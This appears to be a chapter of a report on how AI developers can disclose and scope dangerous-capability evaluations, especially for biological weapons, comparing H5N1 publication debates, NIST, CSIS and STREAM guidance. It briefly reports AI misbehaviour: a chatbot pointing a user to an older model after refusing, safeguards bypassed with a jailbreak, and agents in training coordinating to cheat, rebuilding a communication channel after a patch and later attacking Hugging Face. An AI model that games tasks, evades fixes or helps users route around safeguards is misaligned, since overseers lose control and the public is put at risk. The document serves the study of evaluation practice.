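Resnik (2013), in *H5N1 Avian Flu Research and the Ethics of Knowledge*, asked whether society should publish H5N1 research, give it in full only to responsible scientists, or keep it unpublished and in some cases not do it at all. AI evaluators can also publish scores without the material behind them, or report to a government.

| Form of release | Who can check the result | Main cost |
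|---|---|---|
| Full text | Anyone with the expertise and access to the model | Attackers can read it too, and nobody can withdraw it |
| Redacted text | Outsiders can check the reasoning but can't repeat the test exactly | Readers must trust the judgement of whoever made the cuts |
| Aggregate scores | Outsiders can check little beyond the arithmetic | Readers can't see whether the tasks were realistic or the scoring was fair |
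| Restricted access | Approved readers | Critics without approval can't take part, and approved readers may leak |
| Private report to government | Officials, if they have the expertise | The public can't judge the evidence or the government's response |

Redaction works differently for chatbots than it did for the flu papers. If a model is still available, anyone can ask it the same question, so cutting its answer from a transcript hides little unless the evaluators also hide the question. But a developer can fix its model, which is a reason to wait for the fix before publishing.

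A fix may be incomplete, however. The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic adjusted Claude to refuse to discuss a particular threat to crops. When reporters asked about the same microbe, Claude refused but suggested switching to an older version, which discussed it in detail. Anthropic said it deliberately directed users to older models because they were less likely to provide harmful information.

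Aggregate scores are usually safe to publish, and they let readers follow a model's progress. But they can be almost impossible to interpret, as in Anthropic's 2025 trial of attack planning, where outsiders did not know the maximum score.

A 2025 study of AI and biology in the journal Science restricted access to some of its material. Companies that sell synthetic DNA use software to screen orders for dangerous sequences. According to The New York Times, the researchers found that AI tools could produce thousands of variants that the software missed, and they suggested a way to improve it. A complete list of those variants would help developers test their fixes, but it would also show an attacker what got through. The team, led by Microsoft scientists, published the main findings and placed the sensitive data and code with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science,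 a nonprofit. The material is divided into tiers by hazard. People who want access have to state who they are, where they work and why they need it. Biosecurity experts review the requests, and approved users sign an agreement before receiving anything.

This arrangement provides the kind of gatekeeper that the H5N1 board lacked. It suits the study well because the main users, makers of screening software, are easy to identify. An AI developer's critics are more varied, and some of the most useful might be independent researchers with no institution to vouch for them.

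In its early work on biology, Anthropic spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts probing its models, according to its *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023). The company published only general conclusions, including that the models sometimes gave expert-level information, and privately briefed governments and other AI companies on the details. Readers learned that the company was worried but could not tell whether the evidence justified the worry.

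Officials received a more dramatic private briefing that spring. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at MIT, had asked ChatGPT to help him assemble a pathogen that could cause mass death. *How to solve AI biosecurity*, a forum post, recounts how Rocco Casagrande, a former United Nations weapons inspector, carried the unassembled ingredients into the White House in test tubes. The officials could ask questions that would have been dangerous to ask in public. But nearly three years later, ChatGPT discussed details of the same virus after Times reporters used a standard trick to get past its safeguards. This shows that the private warning had not led to a lasting fix, but not that OpenAI ignored it, since the company's models had changed many times in between.

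### The Relman case and the companies' replies

David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, was on the H5N1 board and voted against publishing Fouchier's paper. An AI company later hired him to test a chatbot before its launch, and in the summer of 2025 he had to decide what to withhold from his own assessment. One evening the chatbot had explained how to make a well-known pathogen resist treatment and how to release it in public. He told The New York Times that the chatbot answered questions he had not thought to ask.

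Relman asked the newspaper to leave out the pathogen's name and other specifics because he feared inspiring an attack. He also declined to name the chatbot, because of a confidentiality agreement with its maker. Most readers would accept his reason for withholding the details about the pathogen, but the agreement is harder to judge. It might protect the public by keeping attackers from learning which chatbot to use, or it might only protect the company from embarrassment. Relman said the company added some safeguards after his tests, but he thought they were insufficient. Outsiders can't check either statement without knowing which chatbot he tested.

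Other scientists gave the newspaper more than a dozen chatbot conversations, some from public models. The reporters printed the general idea of several plans and withheld others that Esvelt considered too dangerous. He and his colleagues worried that the coverage could guide attackers, but they hoped it would push companies to make their products safer. Esvelt argued that companies can't fix a problem if no expert warns them about it.

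OpenAI, Google and Anthropic replied that the conversations did not contain enough detail for someone to cause harm. Google said its biologists had reviewed the Gemini conversations, which came from an earlier model, and found the information publicly available and harmless. It also said its newest models would no longer answer the more serious questions. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, said plausible text is very different from what someone would need to act.

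The laboratory evidence supports Sanderford's distinction, because novices with chatbots often received convincing but wrong advice. The argument that the information was already public is weaker. It is a claim about marginal risk, so the companies would have to show that people could have assembled an equally useful answer with a search engine. The replies quoted in the article don't include such a comparison. Public facts can also become more dangerous when someone selects and combines them, which is why Bostrom rejects the idea that discussing published information can do no further harm.

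The newspaper had seven experts in virology and biosecurity look at the transcripts. One of them, Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins, called some of the suggested strategies "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert, thought the logistical advice could help skilled biologists refine their plans. Readers could weigh these comments against the companies' replies without seeing the plans. But the newspaper chose both the experts and the quotations, and it is suing OpenAI over copyright.

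Some companies have said publicly that they withhold the content of their biosecurity tests because of information hazards, according to Pannu and colleagues. This seems to conflict with the claim that a chatbot's answers are harmless because they are already public. Both could be true, since each fact might be easy to find while the full set of test questions shows which facts matter. A company that makes both claims should explain why its questions are more dangerous than its model's answers.

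### Choosing not to run the test

In September 2026, Anthropic considered a more basic restriction, on further testing, when it wrote about models finding people's homes from their posts. It had limited the test to protect the users' privacy, and it suspected that without those limits the models would be more accurate and the gap between the leading models and the rest might be wider. But it wanted to be "cautious about if and how to further probe this hypothesis".

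That caution concerns further testing, since Anthropic published the results it already had. Bostrom's alternatives to suppressing certain information include investing less in discovering it. The test itself could also do harm here, because the posts came from real people. The models regularly tried to identify them, and in one case two models searched family records using a surname from a user's memorial post for a grandmother.

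The drawback is that outsiders don't learn how well the models would do without the restrictions, while an intelligence agency can find out whenever it likes. Anthropic argues that the existing results already show the danger clearly. This is a good reason to stop if the only question is whether to add safeguards. But how much stronger the safeguards on the best models should be depends on the gap that Anthropic did not measure. Evaluators could get some of the answer by searching for volunteers who had agreed to it.

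### Justified and convenient omissions

If a developer leaves a scenario out of a report and cites an information hazard, outsiders cannot tell from the omission whether the test produced a dangerous plan, went badly, or showed enough uplift to delay a profitable release. Bostrom notes that restrictions on information have often served special interests, and thinks outsiders have good reason to be sceptical when insiders ask for secrecy.

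Secrecy can also backfire, because an attacker who notices that someone is hiding an idea may conclude that it is valuable and study it more closely. Bostrom gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it. Similarly, if a report has one heavily redacted chapter, an attacker could infer which pathway deserves attention, so evaluators may do better to leave out the same kinds of detail in every chapter.

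The usual answer to the problem of trust is an independent reviewer with full access. In 2023 Anthropic called for impartial third parties that could run national security evaluations and protect sensitive information. AISI now comes close to this by testing unreleased models and publishing its own conclusions. Pannu and colleagues want governments to consider a secure private system for developers to share their biosecurity tests with one another and with their governments. That would help developers find weaknesses in each other's tests. But developers all benefit from tests that are easy to pass, so the public would still need a reviewer from outside the industry.

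The H5N1 board shows that full access isn't enough to earn trust. The National Institutes of Health managed the board and had funded both the flu research and some board members' own work. Michael Imperiale, a member who supported publishing both papers, admitted that the possible effect on his funding had crossed his mind, but said he followed his conscience. Anthony Fauci, who ran the institute responsible for much of the flu research, called the idea of retaliation "preposterous".

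Osterholm had a different complaint. He wrote that the March meeting had relied heavily on flu researchers with an interest in the outcome, and that the organisers had not invited the disinterested experts he suggested (Maher, *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications*). The NIH official who directed the board disagreed. An AI company that chose its own reviewers and decided what they saw would face the same objection, whether or not Osterholm was right.

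The board published its vote and the reasons on both sides, so readers who could not see the disputed details still learned that a third of the voting members thought Fouchier's paper too dangerous to publish, and why. AI reviewers could do the same by stating whether the omitted material supports the developer's conclusion, whether safety required each omission, and where they disagreed. Their contracts would have to allow this. Relman, for example, could say publicly that he found a company's safeguards inadequate, but he could not name the company.

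In 2012 the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity said that scientists should identify dangerous research early, instead of waiting until a paper is ready for publication. AI developers could similarly decide before a test which kinds of detail they would withhold and who would review the full results. If a developer later withheld any other kind of detail, the reviewer could question that specific decision.

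## Setting and stating the scope before publication

Before a test begins, a developer can decide what it will keep secret and write down which pathways it will examine, what it will measure, and what result would change its plans. If it waits until the results are in, it can drop the pathway on which its model looked dangerous, or choose the one measure on which the model looked safe, and outsiders could not tell.

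### Three sets of advice

*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a set of voluntary guidelines from the US standards agency NIST, gives the most detailed advice on choosing pathways. It is still a draft, which NIST revised after more than 70 experts commented on the first version. Comments on the revision closed in March 2025, and the entry in Digital Policy Alert's tracker of technology rules, *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, lists no later step.

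NIST asks developers to write "threat profiles" before they train a model. Each profile describes an attacker, the chain of tasks the attacker must complete, how the model could help with each task, and the harm that would follow. NIST also asks developers to record how they chose the profiles, why they think the profiles cover enough, and how they will update the list. Developers then estimate how likely and how damaging each threat is, allowing for the tools attackers already have.

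CSIS wants evaluators to measure how much closer a model brings a particular actor to a particular harm. Its guide, which is a proposal and not an adopted standard, compares the actor's resources to a ladder leading up to a gate. The gate is the point at which the harm becomes feasible for that actor, and its height reflects difficulty, not the number of deaths. An evaluator would report six things:

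- the harm, and the point at which it becomes feasible
- the actor, and the resources the actor already has
- the obstacle that the model removes or weakens
- the resulting change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or required skill
- the human work and physical constraints that remain
- whether the same ability also helps defenders

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* covers a later stage, the design of a study that compares people with and without AI. Its 33 guidelines rest on five principles, which concern whether the study measures the right ability, whether AI caused the difference, how far the result generalises, whether the statistics support it, and whether others can check the work. Under the guidelines, researchers should state which people, task, setting and AI system a finding applies to, and what further evidence would extend it.

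The three documents leave out different things. NIST's draft covers deliberate misuse but excludes accidents, so it would not cover the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. CSIS includes harm that a model causes by itself. *Principles and Guidelines* applies only to studies with human participants and takes the choice of pathway as given, so a team could follow all 33 guidelines while studying a pathway that hardly matters.

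They also differ on statistics. *Principles and Guidelines* sets a significance threshold of 0.5% for new causal claims, instead of the usual 5%, to reduce false alarms. A study would then need about 730 people in each group, instead of 430, to keep an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 5% to 10%. NIST instead wants uplift studies to be large enough to rule out a dangerous effect. That is the better aim for a safety decision, because a small study with a very strict threshold will nearly always find "no significant uplift". The trial guidelines also call for confidence intervals, which would show a careful reader the problem.

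### Eight steps for setting the scope

No single document gives a complete procedure. The eight steps below combine the published advice, and the last column marks the parts that are synthesis and have no direct source.

| Step | Published basis | Synthesis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Name the decision | Ziosi and colleagues, on setting decision criteria first | Matching the tests to the decision |
| 2. List pathways broadly | NIST | Adding harm without an attacker to the same list |
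| 3. Screen the list | NIST | Using the highest credible estimate |
| 4. Test a few in depth | NIST | None |
| 5. Record the rest | NIST; Ziosi and colleagues | A reason for every omission |
| 6. Fix outcomes and analysis | *Principles and Guidelines* | Drafting the conclusion for each possible result |
| 7. Have outsiders challenge the list | NIST, on consulting experts | Doing it before any testing |
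| 8. Name events that reopen it | NIST; CSIS | Exact triggers |

A developer deciding whether to let anyone download a new model has to test it without safeguards, because users can train out the refusals. It also has to allow for attackers who will keep improving their methods, because nobody can recall the copies after release. The decision requires evidence on every serious pathway to harm. For a model on the developer's own servers, evidence that it makes one pathway easier would be enough to justify adding a filter.

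The number of pathways grows quickly. For chemical and biological weapons, NIST suggests three kinds of non-state attacker: an organised violent group, a person with advanced scientific training, and a lone actor or small group with little expertise. It gives three broad scenarios, involving a known agent that spreads between people, a known agent that doesn't, and a new or enhanced agent. It also describes technical, operational and motivational barriers. A model might lower a motivational barrier by making an attack look manageable to someone who would otherwise have given up on it. Combining the attackers, scenarios and barriers gives 27 pathways, not counting those that involve states, cyberattacks or guns.

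Ziosi and colleagues describe established ways to fill such a list. In a structured what-if exercise, a group works forward from prompts about factors such as timing and amounts. In a fishbone analysis, the group starts from a harm and works back to its possible causes. Working backwards seems more likely to turn up plans that cross categories, such as stealing a material by winning over an employee. Past incidents also help, but incident databases often depend on voluntary reports and over-represent cases that attracted attention.

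To choose among chemical and biological scenarios, NIST considers how severe the harm would be, how much the model would add to what the actor could already do, and how likely models are to overcome the barriers in the period under study. Its general advice also includes the number of attackers and their motives, which affect whether anyone would try. This screening is partly circular, because evaluators have to guess how much AI would help before they run the tests that could measure it. If experts wrongly believe that chatbots can't help with a pathway, evaluators will exclude it and won't run the tests that could reveal the mistake.

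Screening on the highest estimate that an expert can defend, instead of the average, gives some protection against wrongly dropping a pathway. Suppose four experts think AI would leave the success rate on a pathway unchanged, and a fifth, who has done similar work, thinks AI would triple it. The average is a factor of 1.4, so a developer that ignored anything below 1.5 would drop the pathway. NIST suggests noting where experts disagree and using the Delphi method, in which they give estimates separately, see one another's answers and revise their own. The first-round answers are worth keeping, because the fifth expert may give way to the majority.

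For the pathways that remain, NIST recommends starting with cheap automated tests and moving to more expensive ones if the results are unclear or worrying. As a shortcut, it says a developer can use the uplift measured in an older model's laboratory trial as a rough upper limit for a new model that does significantly worse on related questions. This doesn't work for the most capable model, because there is no stronger model to compare it with.

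Untested pathways belong in a risk register, a standard record that, according to Ziosi and colleagues, should include the scope, the assumptions, the methods of finding risks and the changes over time. The reason for each omission matters because a pathway left out as "too dangerous to test" may be the worst on the list, whereas "no plausible attacker" is a reassuring reason if it is true.

The Active Site trial shows why developers should decide on the analysis in advance. It ruled out a gain of ten percentage points from AI but not a gain of five, so anyone who set the threshold after seeing the results could choose the conclusion. Developers could also draft the sentence they would publish for each possible result, including an inconclusive one.

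Outsiders can help most while the list of risks to cover is still easy to change. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, describe how outside comments and new policy drafts changed their list. Their first version, in November 2024, covered only the malicious use of dangerous capabilities. They then held a workshop with people from universities, companies, civil society and government, and three months later they published a version that also covered harms such as large-scale discrimination.

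The last step is to name the events that will reopen the list. CSIS calls for a new assessment after any material change in a model's performance, and NIST calls for a plan for adding threats as they appear, but neither says how large a change has to be to count. A developer could commit to specific triggers, such as a ten-point rise on a key test, access to new tools, a real-world case involving a pathway it had screened out, or unauthorised behaviour in training.

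OpenAI seems to have had a warning of the last kind. According to a timeline cited by CSIS, models in training were coordinating to cheat on tasks that were accidentally impossible weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI found out when this caused an outage, patched the immediate weaknesses and resumed training. Within days the agents had rebuilt their communication channel, which they later used in the attack. A rule that unauthorised coordination reopens the assessment would at least have made someone ask what else the agents might coordinate to do.

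### Starting narrow or starting broad

A general-purpose AI model can help with so many activities that nobody can anticipate every misuse, so the risk can't be modelled completely. One response is to study a few well-defined scenarios thoroughly and add others later. Righetti did this when he modelled a single kind of biological attack, and his estimate is specific enough for critics to dispute individual numbers. Ziosi and colleagues cite earlier research warning that catalogues of risks take a long time to build and can look complete when they aren't.

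Raman and colleagues take the other side, arguing that a focus on advanced, "at times futuristic" misuse pushes aside the dangers of current models, along with slower harms such as the decline of democratic norms. When an assessment starts narrow, its first list of harms becomes the definition of danger. Evaluators build tests for the harms on the list and companies base thresholds on those tests, so the tests never produce the evidence that would justify adding a missing harm. Lists do change, but often slowly. OpenAI, for example, took a year to bring manipulation back after removing persuasion.

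Both sides could accept a broad list of risks with narrow tests. Raman and colleagues themselves do something similar, listing eight categories of risk but working through only three cases in detail: CBRN weapons, models that deceive their evaluators, and misinformation.

The list itself adds little to the cost. Suppose a developer lists 40 pathways and spends $20,000 on expert time to screen each one, for a total of $800,000. Six pass the screen, and the developer runs a trial on each at $1.9 million, the cost of the Active Site trial. The whole assessment costs $12.2 million, compared with $76 million for 40 trials. Even the lower figure is too much for a small company. NIST suggests that developers share information about threat profiles to save resources, although every company that relies on a shared list would then miss the same threats.

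A superficial screen is the bigger problem. Suppose AI has made four of the 40 pathways materially easier, and the screen has a 75% chance of finding each one. If its mistakes are independent, the chance of finding all four is 0.75^4, or about 32%. To have a 90% chance of finding all four, it would need about a 97% chance of finding each one.

The developer could check the screen by testing a few rejected pathways at random. This can expose a very bad screen but will usually miss a single error. If the screen wrongly rejected one of the 34, two random tests would have a 6% chance of finding the mistake. If it wrongly rejected ten, two tests would have about a 50% chance of finding at least one.

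Even so, the compromise is better than testing six pathways and never writing down the other 34. But the developer would mislead readers by claiming to have "assessed 40 pathways" when it discussed most of them for only an afternoon.

### What STREAM asks a report to contain

*STREAM (ChemBio)* is a six-part checklist for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. It draws on consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It is meant to help developers write clearer reports and to help outsiders tell whether a report contains enough detail to judge the tests.

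| Part | Examples of what a report should state |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The threat the test concerns, which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out, and a sample question with an answer |
| Test construction and scoring | The number and type of questions, who or what marked the answers, and how far human graders agreed |
| Elicitation | The exact model version, the safeguards that were active, and the techniques used |
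| Model performance | Typical or best scores, the number of runs, and the uncertainty |
| Baseline | How people performed and who they were, or why a human comparison was not feasible |
| Interpretation | The overall conclusion, what would have disproved it, how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreements |

If some details are too sensitive to publish, the developer should show them to an independent body and include that body's statement in the report.

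*STREAM (ChemBio)* covers the quality of the reporting, not of the test. A developer could earn full marks by fully describing an easy test of the wrong pathway. The summary checklist also has no item for pathways that nobody tested, so a high score doesn't mean wide coverage. *STREAM (ChemBio)* offers only preliminary guidance for uplift studies, in an appendix.

STREAM's creators started with chemical and biological tests partly because experts seemed to agree more about thresholds there than in most other fields. They expected the standard to be fairly easy to extend to cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. Version 1 was still current in October 2025, when *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared it with the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro and found gaps in all three. The models came out before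 the standard, so the comparison describes earlier reporting habits, not how well companies have followed STREAM since. No later version appears to have replaced version 1.

### Rewriting two headlines

A scope statement gives the reader a finding together with its limits. Without one, a journalist could have headlined a story on the Active Site trial "AI gives no weapons uplift", and a story on Anthropic's drone tests, in which the model worked alone, "AI-built drones hit 80% of their targets".

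| | "AI gives no weapons uplift" | "AI-built drones hit 80% of their targets" |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | 153 beginners, each working alone | None, since no people took part |
| Steps | Growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a stand-in virus | Writing software to steer a drone into a vehicle |
| Baseline | Internet without AI | None |
| Model | Several from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, mostly from the first half of 2025 | Claude Opus 5 |
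| Elicitation | Four hours of training for users, safety classifiers off | Feedback after each test flight, no internet |
| Outcome | Finished all three tasks: 5.2% with AI, 6.6% without | Hit a parked, brightly coloured vehicle in a simulator: 80% |
| Uncertainty | A change of about −9 to +6 percentage points | Only five trials of 12 launches, and 20% over all nine settings |
| Untested | Trained people, groups, getting materials, release, other weapons, newer models | Help to a human user, getting parts, building the drone, real flight |

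The reassuring headline then becomes:

In a 2025 trial, 153 beginners worked alone for up to eight weeks on three laboratory tasks, the last of which was to produce a stand-in virus. Some had leading chatbots with the safety classifiers off and four hours of training in using them. About the same share finished all three tasks with the chatbots (5.2%) as with only the internet (6.6%), but the trial could not exclude a gain from the chatbots of about six percentage points. It did not test people with laboratory training, groups, newer models, other weapons, or the steps before and after the laboratory work.

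And the alarming one becomes:

Claude Opus 5 wrote software that steered a simulated drone into a parked, brightly coloured vehicle in 80% of launches. The model had no internet access but could revise the software after each test flight. The 80% figure comes from only five trials, and the rate was 20% when the test included harder settings, such as camouflaged or moving vehicles. No one compared the software with what an engineer could write or a group could buy, or measured how much the model would help a person. Nobody built or flew a real drone.

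Even with these limits, the laboratory trial is evidence that the chatbots of early 2025 could not turn most beginners into competent virologists. The 80% figure from the drone test is less certain than it would be if the 60 launches had been independent, because launches in the same trial relied on related versions of the same software.

A scope statement should give the success rates themselves. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts using a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol, compared with people who had only the internet. That could mean the success rate rose from 10% to about 34%, or from 50% to about 82%.

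These statements are too long for a headline, but the first could be shortened to "Chatbots from 2025 did not measurably help beginners finish three laboratory tasks". The headline must keep the actor, the tasks and the date, because without them it would seem to cover every model and every weapon.

A detailed public list of what an assessment did not test could point attackers towards those gaps. NIST considers broad categories of attacker and the factors behind the screening suitable for publication, but advises care with detailed scenarios and newly discovered pathways. Untested categories such as "trained people" and "other weapons" are general enough to publish. The full list, with the reason for each omission, can go to an independent reviewer.
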